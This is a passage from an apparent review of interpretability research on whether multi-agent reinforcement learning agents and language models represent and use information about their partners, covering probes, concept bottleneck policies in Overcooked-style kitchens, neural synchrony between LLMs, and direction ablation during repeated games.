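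The researchers trained the probes on 16 of each partner's 20 episodes and tested them on the other 4, so the test contained no new partners. A linear probe on 128 units can fit almost any set of labels to the average activations of 46 partners, so the probes could have learned to recognise individual partners without finding anything that tracks speed in general. Testing them on partners left out of the training data would show whether they did.

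### Causes and effects of a representation

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained a network with the same variety of partners but no power to assign jobs. Probes recovered less about the partners' speeds from this network than from the original, or even from the network trained with a single partner. The researchers conclude that structured partner modelling emerges when agents can influence what their partners do. They also found that an agent able to act faster than the one in the main experiments learned a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities.

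These comparisons test what causes a representation to form, not what it does once it exists. Changing the training conditions changes every weight in the network, so the resulting agents differ in many ways besides how much they encode about a partner. Similarly, a seedling grown in the dark comes up pale, which shows that light causes the green pigment to form. But the seedling also has a long, weak stem, so its poor growth is not good evidence of what the pigment does. A botanist would have to remove the pigment from a plant grown in the light to find that out. In the causal notation used earlier, Mon-Williams and colleagues apply do(training condition), whereas ablation applies do(activation) and leaves the weights unchanged.

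The network trained with a single partner shows why the difference matters. Its partner's speed never varied during training, so training gave the network no incentive to track speed, yet probes could recover some information about it. This is probably because a faster partner changes what the agent sees, for example by filling the pots sooner, and a recurrent network retains traces of what it sees.

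Part of the gap between the networks may also come from differences in what the agents saw during testing. When the agent couldn't assign jobs, the partner switched from one job to the other halfway through. Before the switch, the agent had no evidence of the partner's speed at the second job. Feeding the same recorded observations to every network would remove this difference.

The researchers also trained "blind" agents that received only their own position, their orientation and what they were carrying. The partners in this experiment only prepared ingredients and varied in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

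Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as partner modelling, but they report only the blind agents' performance, with no probe of their activations. A simpler rule could produce some of the same behaviour. For example, an agent that fetches an onion whenever it fails to collect soup will do more of the work when its partner is incompetent, without storing any estimate of the partner's competence.

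### Ablating the partner's speed

The missing experiment would alter the activations of a trained agent. A researcher could fit a direction in the activations that predicts the difference between the partner's two speeds, then set the component along that direction to its average at every step. The main measure would be how often the agent gives the partner the job that the partner does faster. Partners that are equally fast at both jobs would provide a comparison, because the agent gains nothing from knowing the difference between their speeds.

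If the agent's assignments no longer matched its partners' strengths, but soup production with the evenly skilled partners did not fall, that would mean the agent needs this direction to assign jobs well. If production fell with every partner, the ablation would probably have damaged the agent's general ability to cook. No change would be inconclusive, since the network might hold a second copy of the information or recompute the partner's speed from recent observations.

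Swapping the component's activity between episodes could give stronger positive evidence. The researcher would record the activity when the agent works with a partner that is better at preparing ingredients, then insert it into an episode with a partner that is better at serving. If the partner influences the agent through this component, the agent should wrongly assign the second partner to prepare ingredients.

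Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work, in which an agent starts with the final activation from an earlier episode with the same partner. If the agent adapted faster, the stored activation would be useful, but the improvement might not come from partner information, because the activation also contains information about the kitchen and the agent's own recent actions. Starting other episodes with an activation from the same kitchen but the opposite partner would help isolate the partner's contribution.

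### The social neuron

A team at DeepMind trained agents to learn by watching an expert. Each agent moved around a simulated landscape and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. A scripted expert knew the order but was present for only part of the episode, so the agent had to follow it and later repeat the route from memory. The team first described these agents in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), then published the peer-reviewed version as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

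Both versions describe a "social neuron", a unit in the agent's memory whose activity indicates whether the expert is present. In an example from Google DeepMind (2022), the unit's activation averages around 0.00 while the expert is present and settles around 0.15 after the expert leaves.

The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023) explains how the researchers found such units. They ran a trained agent for 200 episodes, recorded the 512 outputs of its memory at each step, and labelled each recording by whether the expert was present. They then trained a classifier on 70% of the recordings to predict the label. The classifier learned an attention weight for each unit, and the researchers called a unit a social neuron if its weight exceeded 0.05. The social neurons held more than 90% of the total weight.

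The researchers next made what they call causal interventions on the remaining 30% of the recordings. In one, they replaced the social neurons' values with random draws from a distribution resembling each neuron's normal activity. In another, they kept the social neurons and replaced all the other units. As a control, they replaced every unit. Each time, they measured how accurately the classifier could still tell whether the expert was present. The interventions changed only the classifier's test data, not the agent's sensory input or its working neurons, so no agent acted on the altered values.

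A bar chart shows the accuracies, but the text does not give the numbers. The 2022 version describes them as high for agents trained with the full method, and reports that the classifier could reliably detect the expert from the social neurons alone.

These results are about the classifier and don't show that the agent uses the neurons. The classifier placed over 90% of its weight on the social neurons, so randomising them was almost certain to reduce its accuracy. Accuracy would also drop for the earlier example network that stores the label Z but never uses it, because replacing the recorded Z with a coin flip would cut the probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

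Bhoopchand and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten random initialisations. The accuracies varied little, which they interpret as broad agreement on which neurons encode social information. The ten runs were presumably ten classifiers trained on the same agent, because a given neuron in one network has no counterpart in a separately trained one. If so, the agreement shows that the method gives repeatable results on a given network, but it does not show that every such agent develops social neurons. In the 2022 version, they also claimed agreement on how much the neurons affect "task performance", but this claim does not appear in the 2023 version. They did not measure performance in the sphere game in any of the interventions.

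### Why the neuron may have formed

Unlike the Overcooked agents, these agents were explicitly trained to represent their partner. While the expert was present, an "attention loss" penalised the network for errors when it used its memory to predict the expert's relative position. A social neuron could therefore have formed because it helped with this prediction, and it might not influence how the agent moves.

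The researchers also trained agents without the attention loss, which scored zero in the game and had no social neurons that the classifier could find. The paper calls this comparison an ablation, but here the word means training a new agent with one part of the method missing. Like the Overcooked comparison, it tests what causes a representation to form. Because these agents never learned to play, their lack of social neurons could be a result of that failure rather than its cause.

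The paper does contain good causal evidence of another kind, because changing the expert's behaviour changed the agent's. Each correct order earned the same reward when reversed, so the expert could demonstrate either direction. In 1,000 trials, the agent matched the expert's direction in every cycle it completed. But a neuron that only signals whether the expert is present can't store which way the expert went, so other units must carry that information.

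### Overwriting the social neurons during play

The social neurons might switch the agent between following the expert and repeating the route from memory. A researcher could test this by overwriting the neurons' activations during play, using values recorded without the expert while it is present and values recorded with the expert after it leaves. Random values would be a poor choice because they would change at every step, and the added noise alone could disrupt the agent.

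| Effect of overwriting the social neurons | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The agent stops following a visible expert, and stops repeating the route once the expert has gone | The neurons help to switch between following and recall |
| The agent plays normally but predicts the expert's position less accurately | The neurons serve the attention loss and have little effect on movement |
| Neither play nor prediction changes | The neurons are unused, or other units carry the same information |
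| The agent also runs into obstacles and misses spheres in plain view | The ablation has damaged navigation in general |

The same agents contain a "goal neuron", which is active while the agent is inside a sphere. Overwriting it in separate episodes could produce a double dissociation, in which overwriting the social neurons disrupts only the switch to recall and overwriting the goal neuron disrupts only the movement from one sphere to the next. General damage would not easily explain both results.

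### Synchrony between language models

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the UCLA team, studied pairs of models in role-played conversations where the characters had private goals, such as selling a sofa for a good price. The researchers paired each of six models from the Mistral and Llama families with itself and with every other model, giving 21 pairs.

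Just before a model replied, the researchers recorded its activation at every layer. They then fitted linear regressions, one for each combination of layers, to predict the partner's activation at the partner's next turn. They scored the predictions on new conversations with R², the share of variance the regression explains. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the average.

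For each layer of the first model, the researchers kept its highest R² for predicting any layer of the second. They counted negative values as zero and averaged over the first model's layers. If a model had three layers with best values of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, its score would be (0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.3. A pair's synchrony is the average of its scores in the two directions. It was 0.75 for Llama-3-8B paired with itself and 0.46 for Mistral-7B v0.2 paired with itself.

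Two controls tested what this score measures. In one, a passive copy of a model read the same background and conversation but had no instruction to reply, and synchrony fell significantly. In the other, the regression predicted the partner's activation one or more turns later, and synchrony collapsed. A shared topic or a similarity between the two networks therefore can't fully explain the score.

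The exchange of text might explain it, however. A model's activation just before it replies helps determine its words, which then become input to its partner. The influence of any one message fades as the conversation continues, which would account for the lower scores at longer delays. The passive copy also differs from a speaker in that it is not preparing a reply, and this difference needn't be social.

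A separate language model graded the conversations for qualities such as believability and whether the characters achieved their goals. Pairs with higher synchrony received higher grades, with correlations of 0.88 among Mistral pairs, 0.89 among mixed pairs and 0.99 among Llama pairs. Newer models tended to score higher on both measures, so general ability could explain the relationship. Controlling for long-context reasoning left correlations of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.99, but controlling for the ability to follow instructions reduced them to 0.81, 0.71 and 0.27.

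Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining correlations as significant. But Llama and Mistral have only six pairs each, and a standard test gives P ≈ 0.66 for the Llama partial correlation of 0.27 and P ≈ 0.10 for the Mistral one of 0.81. These P values are not from the paper, and they treat the pairs as independent, although many pairs share a model. The researchers acknowledge that only intervention experiments could establish whether the relationship is causal.

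Their regressions could identify which directions to ablate in such an experiment. A researcher could find the directions in one model's activations that best predict its partner's activations, set the model's activations along those directions to their averages before each reply, and grade the resulting conversations. The researcher should also run the instruction-following test on the altered model. As a control, the researcher could ablate directions that predict the partner's activations poorly but whose removal changes the model's wording on unrelated prompts by as much.

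If the grades fell but instruction following and the control conversations did not get worse, the model would depend on those directions in conversation. If instruction following fell too, a loss of general ability would be the better explanation, as the drop to 0.27 among Llama pairs already suggests. If synchrony fell but the grades did not, synchrony would probably be a by-product of exchanging text. As with the chaser, even the first result would not show that synchrony itself matters, because the removed directions probably also affect what the model writes next.

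## Overwriting an agent's estimates of its teammates

Niko Grupen altered what a network encoded about a partner while the two agents were cooking together, which is the step missing from the Overcooked study. He had built the network so that every decision passes through a list of named estimates, such as where the teammate is and which way it faces, so he didn't need a probe to find the information. Grupen calls this design a concept bottleneck policy in his Cornell University doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023). He introduced it with Natasha Jaques, Been Kim and Shayegan Omidshafiei in a workshop paper, *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2022).

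### A policy built around named estimates

The design comes from supervised learning. Koh and colleagues had trained a network to grade arthritis from images of knees by first estimating features that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then basing the grade on those estimates alone. Grupen split an agent's policy in the same way:

ĉ = f(o), then a ~ π_act(a | ĉ)

Here o is the agent's observation, ĉ is the list of estimates and a is the action. The first part, f, receives the agent's own position and orientation and a picture of the 5 × 5 tiles around it. The second part, π_act, receives only the estimates. The network has no memory, so an estimate of a teammate outside the picture can only be a guess based on what the agent currently sees.

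Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the usual PPO loss, which depends on reward. L_C sums the estimates' errors against true values from the simulator. It uses squared error for quantities, such as position, and log loss for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate is holding soup. The agent earns no reward for accurate estimates, so it has no incentive to seek out situations that are easy to describe.

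λ sets the weight given to accuracy. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ between 0.01 and 10. Policies trained with λ up to 0.5 earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO agents with the same architecture. Reward fell when λ was above 0.75, and it dropped to zero at 5 or higher in every environment except the simplest kitchen.

Grupen tested an estimate in a closed loop by overwriting it with another value, zero in the simplest case, and letting π_act choose actions from the altered list. He measured the effect as the fall in average total reward.

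### Teams that coordinate and teams that don't

In Collaborative Cooking, two agents put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it. They share a reward of 20 for each delivery and smaller rewards for intermediate actions. The basic kitchen has a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the agents can succeed with or without working together.

Grupen compared two trained teams in this kitchen. In one, the first agent carried tomatoes to the pot and the second fetched dishes and delivered soup. In the other, each agent cooked alone on its own side. He overwrote all the estimates that both agents had of their teammates and ran 100 episodes with each of five random seeds. The first team's reward collapsed, while the second team's did not fall. The thesis gives the sizes of these effects only in plots.

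The second team serves as a control. It had the same architecture and had the same estimates overwritten in the same kitchen, so the replacement values don't disrupt every such policy. A kitchen where a divider forces the agents to pass items to each other serves as the opposite control. Overwriting the teammate estimates there reduced reward to nearly zero for every policy. In two kitchens where passing items was helpful but not essential, reward fell substantially but not to zero.

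However, the test detects whether agents rely on current information about a teammate, and a team can coordinate without it. An agent could use the number of tomatoes in the pot to decide when to fetch a dish, and the test leaves its estimate of that number intact. Agents can also settle into fixed roles during training. Elsewhere in the thesis, Grupen describes pursuers that never see each other but coordinate because each always approaches from its own side. When the reward doesn't change, Grupen concludes only that the agents lack "explicit" coordination, meaning the direct use of signals from the other agent.

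The workshop paper describes the test as reliable for detecting coordination. Showing this would require running the test on teams that observers had already classified by watching them play, and counting how often its results matched the observers' classifications.

### Why orientation mattered

Grupen next overwrote the coordinating team's estimates of their teammates one at a time. Reward fell only when he overwrote the estimate of a teammate's orientation. Overwriting the other estimates had no effect, so those tests serve as controls within the same network and make it less likely that general damage to the network caused the drop.

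The replacement might still have been an unfamiliar input. Orientation enters the second part of the network as four scores, one for each compass direction, and the trained network may never produce four zeros. Grupen therefore recorded the average scores each agent produced for its teammate's most common orientation. He inserted these scores, then rearranged them to indicate each of the other three directions. The tomato carrier mostly faced south and east, so its teammate often produced confident estimates of those directions and rarely of north or west, but reward fell whichever direction he inserted.

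An unfamiliar value is therefore a poor explanation, but the combination of values could still have been unfamiliar. For example, an estimate that the carrier faces south is normal when the carrier is near the tomatoes but unusual when it is at the pot to the east. Recording actions as well as reward would also have been more informative. If the second agent fetched a dish whenever the inserted scores indicated that the carrier was facing the pot, that would show that it uses the orientation as a signal.

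When Grupen trained new agents that did not estimate a teammate's orientation, reward depended mainly on the estimate of whether the teammate had soup. He concludes that these agents rely on narrow conventions, which may explain why agents trained together often fail with new partners. The result also shows that the signal an agent relies on depends partly on which estimates the researcher includes.

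### Inactive members and divided roles

To find agents that contribute nothing, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself, including its position and orientation. An agent that doesn't know where it is can hardly carry tomatoes, so the team's reward should fall if that agent was doing useful work. Reward fell sharply in a team where both agents worked, but didn't change when he did this to an agent that never moved. In a third team, where only one agent was productive but both shared a workspace, reward fell slightly but noticeably.

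Grupen treats the size of the fall in reward as a measure of how lazy an agent is. This measure could mislead in the third team, where an idle agent that loses track of its position might wander into its partner's path and lower the reward, even though it had contributed nothing. Holding the agent still in a corner would separate the loss of its work from the harm it does by getting in the way.

Grupen also used the method to identify roles in Capture the Flag, where two red agents play two blue ones. At a point in training when the red team had begun to win, he overwrote the red agents' estimates of orientations and flag positions. One red agent's performance depended on its estimates of itself, one blue agent and the red flag, but not on its estimate of the blue flag. The other agent's performance depended on its estimates of every player and both flags. Grupen inferred that the first was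 defending and the second attacking, and a recorded game showed them playing these roles.

### The collision in Clean Up

Clean Up is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent's private interest conflicts with the group's. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if pollution builds up in a nearby river. Grupen added a reward of only 0.01 for cleaning, because agents took too long to learn to clean without it. An agent can therefore do well by eating apples while others clean.

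When Grupen overwrote certain estimates in Agent 1, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 changed together. Both agents also stood idle more often and ended up closer to each other. A natural inference is that they had been coordinating their movements and needed accurate estimates of each other.

To check this, he built a graph of the interventions. Each row x of a table records what happened after one estimate in one agent was overwritten, for example the average reward of every agent. A method called Lasso regression then approximates each row as a weighted sum of the other rows, X, by choosing weights β that minimise

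‖x − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖₁

The second term, α times the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to zero. Each remaining weight becomes an edge between two interventions, meaning that they had similar outcomes.

Grupen illustrates the method with a small game. Agents 1 and 2 each choose between two levers and earn 1 for the correct one. If both are correct, Agent 1 then chooses between two doors and earns another 1 for the correct door. Suppose that overwriting an estimate makes the corresponding choice random. The rules then give these expected rewards:

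| Estimate overwritten | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1's lever | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2's lever | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1's door | 1.5 | 1 |

The graph links Agent 2's lever to Agent 1's door, and Agent 1 can't reach the doors unless Agent 2 chooses correctly. But the two outcomes are similar partly because there are only two doors. With ten doors, overwriting the door estimate would leave Agent 1 with 1.1, while overwriting Agent 2's lever estimate would still leave it with 1.5, even though the agents would depend on each other as before. An edge therefore suggests dependence but doesn't show which agent depends on which.

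In Clean Up, the graph had no edges between Agent 1's estimates of Agent 2 and Agent 2's estimates of Agent 1. It had a strong edge between Agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution's position and its estimate of Agent 4's orientation. The same edge appeared in graphs based on idle time and on the distances between agents.

Grupen explains the edge through the agents' behaviour. Agent 4 regularly left the apple patch to clean the river, and apples then grew in the area it had left. Agent 1 used its estimates of Agent 4's orientation and the pollution to decide when to run there and eat the apples. Overwriting either estimate disrupted this routine, and Agent 1 collided with Agent 2. He concludes that Agent 1 was exploiting Agent 4's cleaning, and that Agents 1 and 2 had learned brittle routines that happened to keep them apart and weren't coordinating.

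In her Stanford lecture *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, Kim (2023) also calls the collision accidental. However, in her slides she describes the dependence the other way round, with Agent 1's orientation important for Agent 4.

The collision supports Grupen's conclusion about Agents 1 and 2. They collided even though their estimates of each other were left in place, so they were probably not using those estimates to avoid each other. The missing edges are weaker evidence, because they mean only that the interventions had dissimilar outcomes, and two interventions can both be harmful in different ways. Direct evidence would be the change in reward when Agent 1's estimates of Agent 2 are overwritten, and when Agent 2's estimates of Agent 1 are.

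The link to Agent 4 is less certain. Perhaps anything that stops Agent 1 mid-route leaves it in Agent 2's way. Forcing Agent 1 to stand still at the same moments, with all its estimates intact, would test this. The regression also has little data. If four agents had ten estimates each, it would be fitting four rewards with 39 candidate rows, and many combinations could fit about equally well.

### Extra information in the estimates

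A named estimate can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the task from extra information about other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to training that requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding anything else. Some models also have a side channel that bypasses the concepts, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes. Grupen's policies have no such bypass, so any extra information must be encoded in the estimates.

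This could easily happen with the orientation scores, though the thesis does not make this argument. Softmax turns the scores (4, 0, 0, 0) into a 95% probability of the first direction, and it does the same with (9, 5, 5, 5). If training used the standard loss for such probabilities, adding a constant to all four scores would not change the loss. The network could use that constant to encode, for example, how full the pot is, and overwriting the orientation scores would delete that information too.

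Projection ablation could test whether the agents use more than the estimated orientation. Subtracting the component along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) turns both sets of scores into (3, −1, −1, −1), which removes the constant and leaves the estimated orientation unchanged. If reward fell, the agents had been using the constant as well.

Grupen tested for leakage by replacing all the estimates with true values during play. Reward fell very slightly, and he concludes that some leakage may exist but that the agents mostly encode the intended concepts. The logic is sound. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that interventions on leaky models can reduce accuracy. But true values also tell an agent about teammates it can't see, which could raise reward and hide a drop caused by removing leaked information. He ran the test on the Clean Up policies, so it doesn't establish what information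 the orientation scores carried in the kitchen.

He also trained policies in which reward could not influence the estimates, and they earned about as much as the originals. This is limited evidence against leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated leakage even in models that learned their concepts before any task. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage also doesn't directly affect performance, so similar rewards can't rule it out. A stricter design would round each estimate to a definite value, such as "south", before passing it on.

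### From built-in estimates to learned ones

Building in the estimates has two advantages over searching for a representation after training. The researcher knows which numbers are supposed to describe the teammate, and the agent's action depends only on the list of estimates. If overwriting an estimate has no effect, the agent can't be relying on a hidden copy elsewhere in the network, although another estimate on the list could carry the same information.

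The disadvantage is that training created the channel. L_C rewards the network for encoding a teammate's orientation whether or not this helps it cook, and π_act then receives the estimate in a convenient form. An ordinary agent in the same kitchen might never encode orientation, or might spread it over many units that also encode other information. Grupen's results therefore show what his agents came to rely on when given these estimates, but an ordinary PPO agent could have learned the same division of labour using different signals.

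A more recent method doesn't need labels. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), agents learn their own concepts, which the researchers name afterwards. These include concepts for teammates, individual enemies, movement and the agent's own state. In one combat scenario, the intact policy won all ten test episodes. Forcing either of two concepts to be absent reduced the win rate to zero, and forcing either of two others to be absent reduced it to 10%. Forcing concepts to be permanently present also lowered the win rate. The agents clearly used these concepts, but a fixed setting may itself be unfamiliar to the network, and a lower win rate alone doesn't show whether the agents' teamwork or their fighting got worse.

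## Removing a direction from language models as they play repeated games

Grupen could overwrite his agents' estimates of their teammates because he had built those estimates into the network. A general-purpose language model has no such built-in estimates, so a researcher has to find a candidate direction in its activations before removing it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari found such a direction and removed it while two copies of a model played against each other. The models then kept changing their moves from round to round instead of settling on one.

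### Four games and a measure of switching

Two copies of a model play each game for ten rounds, choosing A or B at the same time in every round. The prompt lists the payoffs but leaves out the game's name and the number of rounds. The table shows the points a player earns in each case.

| Game | Both choose A | You B, partner A | You A, partner B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
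| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by choosing B whatever the partner does, but both players earn more if they both choose A than if they both choose B. In Snowdrift, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. In Stag Hunt, the best reply is to match the partner's move. In Harmony, A is always best.

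The prompts described each game in one of six ways, for example as a contest between firms or as a friendship. In half of the games, the players also sent each other one-sentence messages before every round. Each player wrote its message without seeing the other's, and neither had to keep its promises, an arrangement economists call cheap talk.

The researchers measured each player's switching rate, the share of the nine transitions between rounds at which the player changes its action. A player that chooses A five times and then B five times has a rate of 1/9, or 11%, and one that alternates throughout has a rate of 100%. A player that draws each move independently, choosing A with probability p, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A rate above 50% means the player's moves depend on earlier rounds.

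The study covered four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Messages cut the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. The rate fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and rose significantly in five.

Two of the models account for most of the average reduction. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 switched at 94.4% of transitions and Granite 3.3 at 91.7%. Messages lowered these rates by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points, but lowered the rates for Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 by only 14.5 and 8.3 points.

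Qwen and Granite mostly alternated between A and B. In Harmony, where A is always best, both Qwen players alternated throughout 591 of 600 games, usually in step with each other. Two players who copy each other's last move can't alternate in step, because if they open with the same move, they never change it. Lorè and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may tend to avoid repeating their latest action. If so, the behaviour that the messages suppressed had little to do with the partner.

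### Building the direction

For the ablation, the researchers used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and only Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers. They recorded 60 games with messages from each model, which gave 1,200 decisions. They then wrote four versions of the prompt for each decision, varying the partner's last move (A or B) and whether the partner's message said it would seek the mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest score.

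The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to choose. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.) If μ_MB is the average activation after a mutual-benefit message and μ_SP the average after a self-prioritising one, the direction is

d = (μ_MB − μ_SP) / ‖μ_MB − μ_SP‖

Each message appeared equally often after each of the partner's moves. Otherwise, the two averages would have differed in the partner's moves as well as its messages, and the models' responses to a message depended on recent play. In a separate test on Gemma, the self-prioritising message produced 11.9 points more expected switching than the mutual-benefit message when the partner had just played A, but 24.3 points less when it had just played B.

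The researchers computed the direction from 780 of the decisions and kept the other 420 for testing it.

### Adding the direction to fixed prompts

Lorè and colleagues first tested steering. They removed the messages from 150 of the held-out prompts, added multiples of d between −2 and 2 to the activation, and measured the score for A minus the score for B. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length. From about layer 18, adding d consistently favoured A more than adding the random direction did.

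The effect was small. In Qwen, each unit of d at layer 22 raised A's lead by 0.209 more than the random direction did. In Falcon, the difference was 0.028. Under the softmax rule, two units would raise the probability of choosing A from 50% to about 60% in Qwen and to 51% in Falcon.

### Removing it during live play

The second test was a projection ablation in a closed loop. The researchers subtracted the component along d at one layer at a time, whenever a model chose an action but not when it wrote messages. For each layer, they compared 60 altered games to 60 intact ones with the same description and random seed. The table gives the change in switching at the later layers, in percentage points.

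| Layer | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | +1.6 | −5.0 |
| 20 | +9.9 | +58.1 |
| 22 | +64.0 | +52.0 |
| 24 | +36.5 | +13.3 |
| 26 | −3.4 | +30.6 |
| 28 | +7.6 | +1.9 |

After correction for the 14 layers tested, neither model showed a significant increase at any tested layer up to 18. Both models showed one at layers 20, 22 and 24, and Falcon also showed one at layer 26.

The early layers may still process the message despite the null results there, because the projection altered only the last token's activations. The activations at the message's tokens stayed intact, and later layers can copy information from them to the last token. The ups and downs after layer 20 are harder to interpret because the researchers fitted a new direction at each layer, so each row tests a different one.

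### Confident alternation

The largest effect was in Qwen at layer 22, where switching rose from 6.0% to 70.0%. This is too high for the ablation to have merely scrambled the model's output and left it choosing at random, which would give at most 50% switching. The altered model's action entropy was also low. This measure of uncertainty runs from 0 for a certain choice to 0.693 nats for an even one, and it averaged 0.125 nats, the entropy of a choice with about 97% of the probability on one action.

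Lorè and colleagues use a formula that separates uncertainty from changes of preference. If a player chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next, the probability that it switches is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the preference moved, and the other two measure uncertainty within each round. A player with p = q = 0.5 switches half the time, all of it from uncertainty. A player that moves from p = 0.97 to q = 0.03 switches 94% of the time, and the first term accounts for 88 of those 94 percentage points. A player that stays at 0.97 switches about 6% of the time. The altered Qwen therefore usually gave one move a high probability, but which move that was kept changing.

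This resembles how Qwen plays when it receives no messages. In the main experiment, it switched at 85.2% of transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages and 13.1% with them. Perhaps messages reduce switching through this direction, and Qwen goes back to alternating when the direction is removed.

In Falcon, removing the direction probably did more than block the messages. Falcon's switching rate was 35.5% with messages and 52.3% without them, a difference of 16.8 points, while removing the direction at layer 20 raised the rate by 58.1 points. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments ran the models in different software.

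### How one changed action spreads

In live play, each action becomes part of both players' next prompts. Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have been choosing A, and an ablation makes one of them choose B in round 4. That player earns 5 points and its partner earns 0, and both results appear in the players' next prompts. If the partner retaliates with B in round 5 and both then return to A, each player has switched twice, so one altered choice has produced four switches out of the pair's 18 transitions.

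*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), contains an example of such feedback in unaltered models. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they played each other. When any of them played Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that nearly always defects, the pair fell into mutual defection.

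Lorè and colleagues also tested messages on fixed histories, by taking decisions from finished games and recomputing the probability of each action with the latest message deleted. In Granite, the message had almost no effect on expected switching, although messages had cut switching by 73.5 points in live play. In Qwen, the message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, compared with 83.2 in live play. Such a test can miss much of the effect of messages because deleting one leaves the earlier ones in the prompt, along with the run of steady moves they helped to produce.

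Feedback might also explain why adding the direction had so little effect on Falcon and removing it had so much. But the two changes may also have differed in size. The researchers added at most two units of d, whereas projection removes the whole component, which could be many times larger. Projecting the direction out on the fixed prompts would show how much of the effect arises before any feedback. In the live game, the projection applied to every action choice and so affected both players. Altering only one player would show how much the other's reaction adds.

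### What else the direction might contain

Lorè and colleagues used random directions as a control for steering, but not for ablation. They did not project a random or unrelated direction out in any of the altered games, so they conclude that the ablation shows sensitivity to removing this component, but not that the effect is specific to it. The chaser study at least had a control for this, which removed as much variance from other dimensions.

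A single random direction would be a weak control, because removing one from such a large network would probably change nothing. A better control would be a direction built the same way as d from two messages about an unrelated subject, provided the activations had about as large a component along it as along d.

The researchers also point out that a mutual-benefit message favours A in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a self-prioritising one favours B, so d may represent a preference for the letter A rather than anything about the partner's intentions. If a model prefers A but also tends to avoid repeating itself, removing d might take away that preference and cause the model to start alternating.

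The study never varied the labels or their order. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts would help to separate these possibilities. Adding the direction should favour B when B is the cooperative action if the direction represents the partner's intentions, but should still favour A if it represents the letter.

The sample was also small, with ten games for each of the six descriptions at each layer. The 60 games together are enough to detect a rise of 64 points, but ten per description are too few to compare the descriptions with each other.

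### Persistence and cooperation

A player that always cooperates and a player that always defects both have a switching rate of zero, so the rate would not change if an ablation turned steady cooperation into steady defection. The null results up to layer 18 therefore do not show whether removing the direction there changed which action the models settled on.

In the main experiment, messages made play more cooperative as well as steadier. The share of A choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the average score rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round. A choices also rose in Harmony, but this is weak evidence of more cooperation, because a purely selfish player would choose A there too.

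For the ablated games, the researchers report how often the models switched actions but not how often they chose A. The switching rate still gives a minimum for how often they chose B, because a player that changes its action k times must choose each action at least k/2 times. At a switching rate of 70%, the altered Qwen players changed actions 6.3 times per game on average, so they must have chosen B in at least 31.5% of rounds. In the main experiment, Qwen with messages chose B in 9.5% of rounds. If the intact games in the ablation test were similar, removing the direction made Qwen less cooperative.

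But this result follows from the alternation, and any disturbance that made a cooperative player alternate would produce it. It is therefore not evidence that the direction represents cooperation. To establish that, a researcher would need to show that changing the component changes how much a model gives up for its partner.

### Steering generosity in the dictator game

The dictator game offers a more direct measure. One player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say, so a purely selfish player keeps everything. Each game is a single decision without feedback. Several groups have added directions to a language model's activations and measured how much it gives away in this game, to test whether the directions are sufficient to change its behaviour.

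Ji Ma proposed one such method in a 2025 preprint, *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, and published a revised version as *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026). The model, Llama 3.1-8B, played characters of varying age and gender who could transfer up to $20. Ma computed a direction for gender by subtracting the average activation for male characters from the average for female ones. He then removed its overlap with the directions for other variables, such as age, and kept only the part along a "decision" direction, which separates giving $10 from giving nothing.

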